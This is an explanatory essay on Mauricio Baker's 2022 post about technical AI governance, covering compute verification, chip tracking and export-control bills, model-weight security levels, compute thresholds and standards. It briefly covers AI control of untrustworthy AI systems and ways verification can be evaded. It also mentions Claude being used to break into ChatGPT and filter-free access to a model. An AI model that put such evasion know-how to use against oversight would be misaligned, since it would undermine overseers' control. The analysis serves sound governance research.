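# Mauricio Baker's "AI Governance Needs Technical Work" and careers in technical AI governance

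## The 2022 post and what it counts as technical governance work

AI governance is the set of rules, norms, institutions and agreements through which people make and enforce decisions about AI. It includes statutes, treaties, industry standards, and company policies on whether to release a model. Much of it is work for lawyers, diplomats and policy analysts, but some of it needs engineers or statisticians to answer questions such as how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do, and whether its developer has told the truth about either. Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tools whose main purpose is to help AI governance succeed. Many of its questions concern compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised data-centre chips, which are easier to count and monitor than ideas or software.

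People with technical skills who worry about the dangers of AI have often thought they had to choose between alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and policy work, which would leave most of their technical skills unused. In *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, published on 5 September 2022 under the name Mau, Mauricio Baker proposed a third option: technical work that helps AI rules succeed. The essay, listed as an eight-minute read, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Baker posted a copy the same evening on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers.

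### Baker and the forerunners

Baker trained in technical fields before working on governance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Mauricio Baker* lists a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford, then contract work for OpenAI's Policy Research team and two years at RAND, an American policy research institute. Baker is now a doctoral student in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science and remains a fellow at RAND.

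Baker's research since 2022 has stayed close to one kind of work the essay recommended, verification, which means checking that a company or state is following an agreed rule. Seven months after the post, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined how states have checked each other's compliance with nuclear agreements and what a treaty on AI could borrow. The MATS profile *Mauricio Baker*, written for the research mentoring programme's winter 2027 cohort, offers projects on verifying AI treaties.

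One forerunner of the idea was *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), in which Brundage and colleagues asked how AI developers could make claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy that outsiders could check. They analysed ten institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. They treated verifiable claims as only one part of trustworthy development, and added that the existence and enforcement of relevant laws matter greatly.

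A year later Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer by training, published a four-part series on compute. In the third part, *Compute Governance and Conclusions* (2021), he argued that compute is easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it takes up physical space, it uses a lot of energy, and a few firms dominate the chip supply chain. Compute governance now means using control over chips, or knowledge of them and their use, to shape AI development. Heim also urged more people to become experts in AI hardware, as Baker later did in his career advice. Baker's contribution was to group such work with several other kinds under one heading and to address it to people choosing a job.

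### The definition and the versions of the text

Baker defines technical AI governance work by two conditions. The work must be technical, such as hardware or machine-learning engineering, or draw heavily on technical expertise. It must also affect the course of AI mainly by making governance interventions more likely to succeed, rather than by making progress on technical safety problems or building up the communities that work on them.

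The technical condition is easy to meet: even a grantmaker who writes no code qualifies if judging proposals requires knowledge of chips. Whether work counts therefore depends mostly on the word "mainly", which concerns how the work does good, regardless of its subject. As a result, two people could write the same software and be in different fields, and classifying a project requires guessing who will use the result.

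A footnote widens the governance condition to include creating knowledge that enables decision-makers to develop and pursue better interventions, so the work need not serve a rule someone has already chosen. Without the footnote, much of the essay's list would be hard to justify, since forecasting AI progress, for example, doesn't enforce a rule. The list covers engineering that makes rules enforceable (in hardware, in software, and in detecting heat and electromagnetic signals), information security, forecasting AI development, technical standards, grantmaking or management in any of these areas, advising on them, and a catch-all for anything Baker had missed.

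The essay exists in three versions, so anyone quoting it should know which one they are using. The original dates from September 2022. A course provider, AI Safety Fundamentals, hosts a version with updates from April 2023. In that version, the familiar options are "technical safety work" and "non-technical governance work", whereas the forum text uses the term "alignment". The updated version also gives a higher estimate of the number of people in the field, links to a fuller technical paper on hardware, and mentions ARC Evals, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as an example of evaluation work.

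Later still, Baker added a note at the top of the forum post, naming four categories that the original "under-emphasized or missed". These are AI control (ways to oversee and constrain AI systems that may not be trustworthy), model evaluations, forecasts of hardware trends, and cooperative AI (research on designing AI systems that avoid costly coordination failures). The note is undated but probably comes from later in 2023, since the course version lacks it and Baker writes in it that fuller introductions to the field are expected in early 2024.

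AI control is the only entirely new item in that note. The earlier text already covered methods for auditing models, discussed AI forecasting at some length, and mentioned cooperative AI in a footnote. Of the additions, AI control also fits the definition worst. A company that monitors and restrains its own untrustworthy model lowers the risk directly, whether or not any rule requires it, which looks much like technical safety work. Cooperative AI has the same problem, at least where the research aims to change how the systems themselves behave.

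### The definition in *Open Problems*

Two years after the post, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024, revised 2025) gave a more academic account. It defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", where "technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. Baker is one of the paper's 33 authors, but according to a note on the first page, for everyone but the two lead authors, authorship does not imply agreement with everything in it. Shortly before the paper's release, Bucknall said in a talk of the same title that several definitions were available and that the group had settled on one.

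Reuel and colleagues describe three ways in which technical work can help. It can identify where governance is needed. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can better predict the risk from deepfakes. It can inform a choice between policies, such as registration and disclosure requirements for developers. It can also enhance policy options by providing ways to enforce rules or comply with them. Baker's main text is mostly about enhancing options, and the footnote includes the other two kinds of work.

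Watermarking shows why policymakers need technical advice. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated content that software can detect but people cannot perceive. Bucknall (2025) recalls in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* that policymakers enthusiastically took up the idea while it was unclear whether anyone could build a watermark that a determined person could not remove. Rewording a text may be enough to remove its watermark.

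Most of the paper lists unsolved problems. Reuel and colleagues sort them by capacity, meaning something a person governing AI would want to be able to do, and by target, meaning the part of an AI system the capacity applies to. The targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment.

| Capacity | What it means | A problem from the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Telling whether a data centre is training a model, running one, or doing something other than AI |
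| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Giving third parties access to models |
| Verification | Checking claims about how a system was built and how it behaves | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting the parts of a system from unauthorised access, use or tampering | Preventing the theft of models |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into concrete procedures or standards | Translating governance goals into regulatory requirements |
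| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development and its effects are changing | Mapping the supply chain |

Assessment, access, verification and security each combine with every target, making a grid of sixteen cells. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring apply across all the targets. Reuel and colleagues do not claim that the capacities are exhaustive or that they never overlap.

The two definitions differ more than their wording suggests. Baker, writing for people choosing a career, defines a kind of work, so managers and part-time advisers can qualify. Reuel and colleagues define a body of analysis and tools, and require only that it support governance, without Baker's "mainly". Their catalogue also covers a broader range of subjects, including not only tamper-resistant chips but also copyright licences for training data and the environmental impact of AI. Baker's two conditions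 don't exclude such problems, but the essay focuses on large-scale risks, and its estimate of the field's size counts only people who focus on those.

Reuel and colleagues leave out technical work that directly improves the performance, safety or robustness of AI systems, the use of AI by governments, and the use of AI to defend against harms from AI. In a footnote, however, they allow safety work that supports governance. Their catalogue therefore includes machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, and models that resist malicious modification, both of which a safety researcher would recognise as safety research.

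Unlike the 2022 essay, the paper also warns against "techno-solutionism", the reliance on technical fixes alone for complex social problems that often involve disputed values. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems. Many of the tools in the catalogue are speculative, and some could do harm if misused. A chip feature that lets a regulator see the largest training runs, for instance, might also let someone spy on people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes. Reuel and colleagues say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Engineers cannot settle, for example, how the countries that AI affects should take part in international decisions about it.

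In 2022, a software engineer who had moved into AI policy raised much the same point in a comment under the post, asking who would use these tools and how they could do so responsibly. Baker agreed that the question was important, but said the essay was for technical readers, who would probably have limited interest in governance and would already be thinking about the effects of their work. Baker added that this last assumption might be too optimistic.

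### Hard cases

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule under which the most advanced models must be tested for whether they would make it easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and developers must deal with any unmanageable risk before they deploy a model on a large scale. An engineer who builds such a test for the body that enforces the rule is plainly doing technical governance work. If a developer runs the same test on its own model, finds a problem, and retrains the model until the problem goes away, that is progress on a technical safety problem, which Baker's definition leaves out. The engineer may not know which use will come first, and often the test will have both.

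A company might also have publicly promised to hold back any model that fails the test. Company policies are a form of governance, so the test supports governance in this case too, even though no outsider enforces the promise. Someone still has to find out whether the test measures the right thing. Baker and colleagues note that a regulator could confirm a model's score beyond doubt and still need a separate analysis of whether the rule addresses the danger. Under the 2022 footnote, that analysis also counts as technical governance work.

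Security is harder to classify. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Baker lists protecting them as governance work, partly because thieves might deploy an unsafe model, but good security would prevent that even without AI rules. The better argument is that a rule about who may deploy a model binds the developer but does not reach a thief with a copy, so it achieves little if the weights leak. Securing the weights meets the governance condition when a rule depends on them staying secure. A company may do the same engineering to protect its weights from commercial rivals, in which case any help to governance is a by-product. Reuel and colleagues avoid the difficulty by listing the prevention of model theft under security, whatever the motive.

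Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, is mostly safety work under Baker's definition. It becomes governance work when its purpose is to inform an auditor or a regulator. Reuel and colleagues include it for that purpose. Their questions on assessment include how analyzing a model's internals could improve understanding of its capabilities and weaknesses, and how far such an analysis applies to other models. A researcher who wants to know how a model does arithmetic is not doing governance work under either definition, though a method from the project might later be useful to an auditor.

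A lawyer who drafts a compute threshold clearly helps governance, but it is less clear whether the work is technical. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 used one to decide which training runs developers had to report. Whether drafting a threshold is technical depends on how much of the drafting requires an understanding of training, and the phrase "draws heavily on technical expertise" doesn't specify how much is enough. Reuel and colleagues class law as non-technical governance work. That covers writing the legal text, but leaves open whether the person who chooses the number is doing technical work.

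In practice the two jobs are hard to separate. Bucknall describes setting a threshold as a back-and-forth between technical experts and policymakers. The experts propose how to count the compute that went into a model and which parts of its development to include. Policymakers look at what each proposal would do, perhaps decide that they want to cover only a handful of models, and ask the experts to try again.

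## Why enforceable AI rules may need engineers

Much of Baker's list rests on an argument about enforcement, which the essay gives in three sentences and fills out in footnotes. In steps, it runs:

1. For AI to go well, countries or companies may need to coordinate, or governments may need to regulate.
2. Agreements and regulations work only if someone can catch violators and penalise or stop them.
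3. Decision-makers will accept enforcement only if it does not expose too many secrets or cost too much.
4. In 2022 nobody had methods that met these demands.
5. Engineers therefore have to build them.

A developer or country that fears falling behind its rivals may deploy a system before it is safe, and enforceable agreements would let them all hold back together. If international agreements are impossible, Baker thinks domestic regulation might be enough, provided that one country or a few like-minded ones lead in AI. Baker says only that we "may" need any of this, so a reader who expects market pressure or better alignment research to solve the problem need not accept the rest of the argument.

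The claim that rules work only when someone can enforce them is open to dispute, because AI governance includes norms, and people follow many norms without inspectors. The claim is most plausible where breaking a rule brings a large advantage that rivals cannot see. Baker and colleagues point to leading AI companies that fell short of their commitments to invest in safety, and to American and Chinese lawmakers who backed away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind each other. These cases suggest that competition weakens promises nobody checks, but they can't show that governments would agree to more if checking were possible.

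The last step is also weaker than it looks. Baker asks whether readers know of an acceptable way to tell if a developer is training an unsafe system in a distant data centre, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, relies on a broad range of equipment. But a regulator may also lack legal powers or inspectors. A government can demand records and question staff under oath inside its own borders. Engineers are needed most for enforcing rules between states that distrust each other and will not let foreign officials read their companies' files.

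### The devices Baker proposed

Baker called the hardware ideas speculative. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data through network switches, which route traffic between servers. A device on a switch might detect the traffic of an unusually large run. Regulators could then leave smaller users alone, which Baker thought would be much easier politically than regulating all compute.

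Other proposals use an on-chip mechanism, a function built into an AI chip that records, reports or restricts how the chip is used. Chips that counted their operations would let an agency monitor how much compute each data centre or organisation was using. A more forceful mechanism would disable the hardware unless someone kept renewing its authorisation. Baker suggested that this could peacefully interrupt a rogue organisation's training run early on.

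Switch devices and counters reveal nothing about chips that the authorities don't know about. An authorisation lock could still stop such chips once their authorisation lapsed, but older chips made without the lock would keep running. Baker proposed finding hidden chips by the heat and electromagnetic signals they give off, using equipment inside data centres, satellite images, or readings taken from a nearby road. Machine learning could help search the images. These methods would have to work even though the owner of a secret data centre will try to hide the signals.

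Baker wanted the hardware to be secure, privacy-preserving, cheap, tamper-indicating (interference leaves a trace) and tamper-proof. In a footnote, Baker acknowledged that literal tamper-proofing might be infeasible, and that it might be enough if tampering at scale were prohibitively expensive or made the device destroy itself.

These properties conflict. Security is expensive and often slows chips down, and one hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for it. A device that is only tamper-indicating is easier to build, but someone has to inspect it in person, and every visit lets an outsider into a building full of trade secrets. Tamper-proofing reduces the need for visits, but when combined with an authorisation lock, it gives whoever issues the authorisations power over the owner's business.

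### What a count of operations can prove

Take a rule that applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the number in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and that training uses 40% of that capacity. The company then performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

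Dividing 10^26 by this rate gives 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days. An inspector who reads the counters every six months would catch the smaller company's run in progress, but the larger company could start and finish a run between visits.

Suppose that after 174 days the counters on the 10,000 chips add up to 6 × 10^25 operations. If the counters are reliable, the regulator knows that no model has crossed the 10^26 threshold on those chips alone. But the company could have supplied the missing 4 × 10^25 operations with about 6,700 undeclared chips working at the same rate for the same 174 days. A total above 10^26 would be less conclusive, because the company might have trained several smaller models, or used the operations to answer customers' questions with a finished one. Counters are therefore useful only alongside ways to find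 undeclared chips and to tell what the operations were for.

### From nuclear inspections to six layers

Arms control offers some evidence that equipment can make agreements possible. A commenter on the 2022 post noted that new ways of monitoring had often enabled arms control treaties. The commenter gave the example of sensors at missile factories under the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

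In a 2023 study of nuclear verification covering three types of agreement, Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would shrink to a level that states had managed in nuclear arms control. To prepare, engineers would need to develop private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware once inspectors have access to it. Governments would need to set up an early, incomplete verification system, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly if the political need arose.

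The nuclear record also shows that states will share sensitive information under the right conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and representatives of the inspected country accompany inspectors throughout their visits. But formal inspection has limits, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

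The 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues asks what such a system would look like for AI. It covers only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and draws on published research and interviews with 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware and international relations. Under the scheme, organisations would confidentially declare their large clusters of chips and what they did with them. An inspecting body would then have to establish four things:

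- that the organisation really did the training or other work it declared;
- that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules;
- that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- that there are no large undeclared clusters.

A violator will exploit whichever check is least likely to expose the violation, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. The counter in the example above helps mainly with the third.

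Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle do all four jobs by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they ran | Current features are probably not robust, and insecure chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
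| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did, while trusted computers re-run samples of it | Estimates are imprecise, and some technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can confidentially see and dispute some of their employer's declarations | Success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
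| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

Chips already have some of the features the first layer needs. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which is meant to let one party test another's secret model without either seeing the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and a hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

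Separate devices avoid some of this, because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security from the start. But these devices have to infer what a chip is doing from outside, which introduces errors. The 100,000 chips in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so an 8% error would be about as large as a run of 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small fraction of undeclared use.

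They conclude that the chip-based layers, whether built into the chips or attached to them, will probably be possible to circumvent until research and infrastructure improve substantially. But they found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, which suggests that the task is difficult but not hopeless. Satellite images, including infrared ones, are less important than in 2022. The paper lists them among 15 supplementary methods that are either too limited to complete one of the four checks or clearly possible to evade.

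This result supports the 2022 argument by confirming that adequate technical methods are missing and that engineers have plenty to do. It also weakens the argument, because three of the six layers depend on people, and governments could use those three soonest. The published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues expect informants to become a weaker safeguard if AI takes over more of the engineering, which would make the technical layers more important.

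Also in July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a report on the same subject that considers how states could verify each of several possible international agreements. Baker and colleagues start from a single general goal because, they argue, most rules pose the same problem of finding out which models, data and code an organisation used. Their approach is more useful to an engineer deciding what to build, while the Oxford report suits a negotiator with a particular agreement in mind.

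### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The closest thing to Baker's proposals in current American politics is the enforcement of export controls on AI chips, which has little to do with AI safety treaties. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so officials need to know whether chips sold elsewhere stay where they are supposed to be. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. It was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. If so, chips can end up in the wrong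 place even when the seller follows the rule, and verification is meant to close that kind of gap.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since the chip may be far off or the network may be congested.

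Nvidia already has a version of this. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

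Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026. That version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Location signals would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits, so the law might create less work for engineers than its name suggests. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it.

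The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on some customers makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for the simpler kinds.

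Nvidia's objection to remote shutdown is more serious. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. This objection is somewhat persuasive against Baker's idea of hardware that needs authorisation to keep running, since anyone who stole the power to authorise could disable a data centre. It is much less so against a chip that only reports its location.

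By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. It was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders wanted to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders expected to release the text within days. Beijing had denounced the plan in July.

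Location checks would still leave a large gap because they don't detect remote use. At the hearing, Scott also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip in a Malaysian data centre can pass every location check while someone in China trains a model on it. To catch that, a regulator needs to know who is using the chip and for what, which raises the harder problems in the 2025 paper again.

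### Perfectionism and misuse

The commenter who cited the missile-factory sensors also said that engineers had hindered negotiations on the treaty to ban nuclear tests. The engineers designing the monitoring system aimed for more certainty than the governments needed politically. Drawing on work by Richard Burns, the commenter said this delayed the talks and helped opponents portray the treaty's guarantees as inadequate.

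AI verification could go the same way, particularly because its researchers publish long lists of its weaknesses. Baker's later work offers a partial answer. The 2023 study recommends starting with an incomplete system, and the 2025 paper combines several imperfect layers and allows for an inspecting body that might settle for, say, 90% confidence. But the required level of confidence is a political decision, and engineers can't know when a system is good enough until negotiators make it.

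The other objection, that these tools could be misused, came from the software engineer who asked who would use them. Baker replied by asking whether any particular misuse stood out as especially important, and got no answer in the thread. Spying is one danger. A government that can switch chips off could also use that power to coerce another country.

Baker and colleagues take this more seriously in the 2025 paper than Baker did in the essay. They warn that verification could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to very large users of compute, have both sides examine the monitoring devices, and restrict what information the devices can send out. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action. In a milder version of the authorisation scheme, the inspecting body could see every request to keep chips running but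 could not refuse any. Better lie-detection technology would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because it could be abused. They do not say which organisations should do the verifying, so the software engineer's question about who would hold these tools remains open.

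## Information security, forecasting, standards and the other work on the list

Even a regulator that knew where every chip was and what it had computed could lose control of a model if someone copied its weights. Baker's essay therefore lists information security alongside the enforcement tools, and gives three ways it helps governance. First, it makes theft less likely, which reduces the risk that a developer who fears theft will rush out its own model with little testing. Second, secure systems at a regulator could assure companies that an inspection will not expose their secrets, and assure the regulator that the data it receives is authentic. Third, security at hardware companies could help keep the chip supply chain in a few allied countries, where governments can control it more easily.

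### How well developers protect model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of the usual security benchmark, explains why the weights deserve more protection than other parts of a model. Reproducing a frontier model takes data, methods and compute, and the compute for GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough chips to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because they fill terabytes and few employees need to read all of them. But customers expect to use the model online at any hour, so a company can't simply disconnect the computers that hold it.

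RAND interviewed 32 experts and found 38 distinct ways to attack AI model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

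Leading developers seem to be stuck around level 3. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) recounts a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

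None of these judgments is based on a full inspection. Thiergart gave a personal estimate, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the 2026 assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic largely conceded the main point in its August risk report. According to Faisal, the company described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown exploits as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no frontier developer could yet stop them.

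Because the levels refer to attackers, a company that doesn't improve its security will slip down the scale as attackers improve. AI is already helping them. In September 2026, participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to Rao (2026), *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows why better engineering may not be enough. It recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic will not commit to this alone, because it thinks that if careful developers paused to improve their protections, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company that would otherwise have to pay for level 4, but Baker made the same argument for enforceable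 rules in 2022. Good governance would also reduce the security each company needs because, according to the policy, developers bound by the same credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic makes the more modest promise to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It has also tried running its main work under extreme security, in environments cut off from outside networks. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

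### Leaks that leave the weights in place

Even perfect protection of a model's weights would leave other ways to access the model. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. Nobody took the weights, but for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

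A rival can also copy much of what a model does by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. Training methods are another target, and Thiergart points out that a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code. RAND has since extended its five security levels to such "algorithmic insights" and counted 44 ways to attack them. A rule that assumes only the original developer has a certain capability could therefore fail even if nobody steals the model's weights.

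Baker's other two uses for security have received less attention. One project that could help a regulator is Anthropic's prototype for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It runs on live traffic, and the work has already uncovered one harmless fault. Anthropic built it to protect itself, but an inspector needs the same kind of check to find out whether a company is running the model it declared. The prototype would be useful for that only if its results could convince someone who does not trust Anthropic.

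On the supply chain, Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Such leaks could help other countries make their own advanced chips, and export controls and chip-based verification would then cover a smaller share of the world's compute.

### Forecasting and the numbers in rules

Forecasters measure how quickly AI is changing and extend the trends. Baker thought this could help governance researchers prepare for new capabilities and decide which work is urgent. It could also supply the numbers in regulations, such as how many operations a training run should involve before it counts as risky. Baker also gives the example of estimating how much more it costs to spread training over several sites, which affects enforcement. If the extra cost is small, a regulator who looks only for very large data centres will miss some of the training runs that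 matter.

Compute thresholds show how quickly such a number can go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that frontier training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Compute that grows by a factor of *g* each year takes ln 10 / ln *g* years to grow tenfold, which is between 17 and 20 months at the rates Epoch AI estimated. If growth slowed to threefold a year, a tenfold increase would take 25 months.

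The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold at 10^26, as the revoked federal order did. When European negotiators agreed on the EU threshold in December 2023, only a few models, such as GPT-4, were thought to exceed it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

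The European threshold is now too low if lawmakers meant to regulate only the few most advanced developers, because it covers too many models. But it may cover too few if they were worried about anything as capable as GPT-4, since developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute required falls to a third each year, and a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A capability that took that much compute when the law passed would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later, and a developer could reach it without triggering the rule. Raising the threshold to keep pace with the frontier would leave even more models of that capability unregulated.

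A forecaster can therefore tell lawmakers when a threshold will stop serving its purpose, but lawmakers have to decide what that purpose is. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

Anthropic has built a forecast into its own policy more directly. One trigger for stricter protections is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, to two years' progress in one, that AI's own contribution to research could plausibly explain. If better hardware and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain a year, the usual combined gain is ninefold, and the trigger would be about 81-fold. Applying the trigger therefore requires an estimate of the usual rate, and a small error in that estimate changes the trigger a lot. With a baseline of eightfold instead of ninefold, the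 trigger would be 64-fold. The estimate may matter soon, because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

### From research to a standard

Baker worries that researchers may discover good safety methods that too few companies adopt. Technical standards could help because they describe a method precisely enough for others to apply and check, and a law can then refer to the standard. Baker adds that standards might let competitors agree on safety limits without breaking antitrust law.

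Research on securing model weights has partly carried over into regulation. RAND's 2024 report turned its findings into a benchmark for each security level, with a list of protective measures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but doesn't define "adequate". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was supposed to supply the detail. A March 2025 draft set RAND's level 3 as a minimum. The final code dropped the label and calls for each company to define which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing.

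This is close to level 3 in substance, but it is harder to test because an auditor has to start from each company's own goal instead of a shared benchmark. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act until the EU has a formal standard for these models, and that could take a long time. The Commission asked European standards bodies to deliver standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, which fall under a different part of the Act. The standards bodies missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on those standards.

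Engineers have begun to write a standard for the top level as well. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version for AI data centres, meant to be easy to update and to reduce developers' productivity as little as possible. Auditors cannot test a data centre against a real attack by a foreign intelligence agency, so the standard has to name particular controls, and its value depends on whether those controls would stop such an attack.

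A finished standard also needs someone to enforce it. RAND has outlined several arrangements, including a government regime for high-risk developers, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. The government regime would cover companies that don't want to take part, while participation in the other two would depend on how much a developer gains from federal contracts or a certificate.

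### Model evaluations

In 2022 Baker covered model auditing in one bullet point under software engineering. An audit might show that a model has capabilities that current safety methods cannot handle, so its developer may not deploy it yet. Model evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do, and within about a year of the post they had become the main work of new organisations. ARC Evals, which Baker added to the essay in April 2023, became the independent evaluator METR. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and testing advanced models is among its central tasks.

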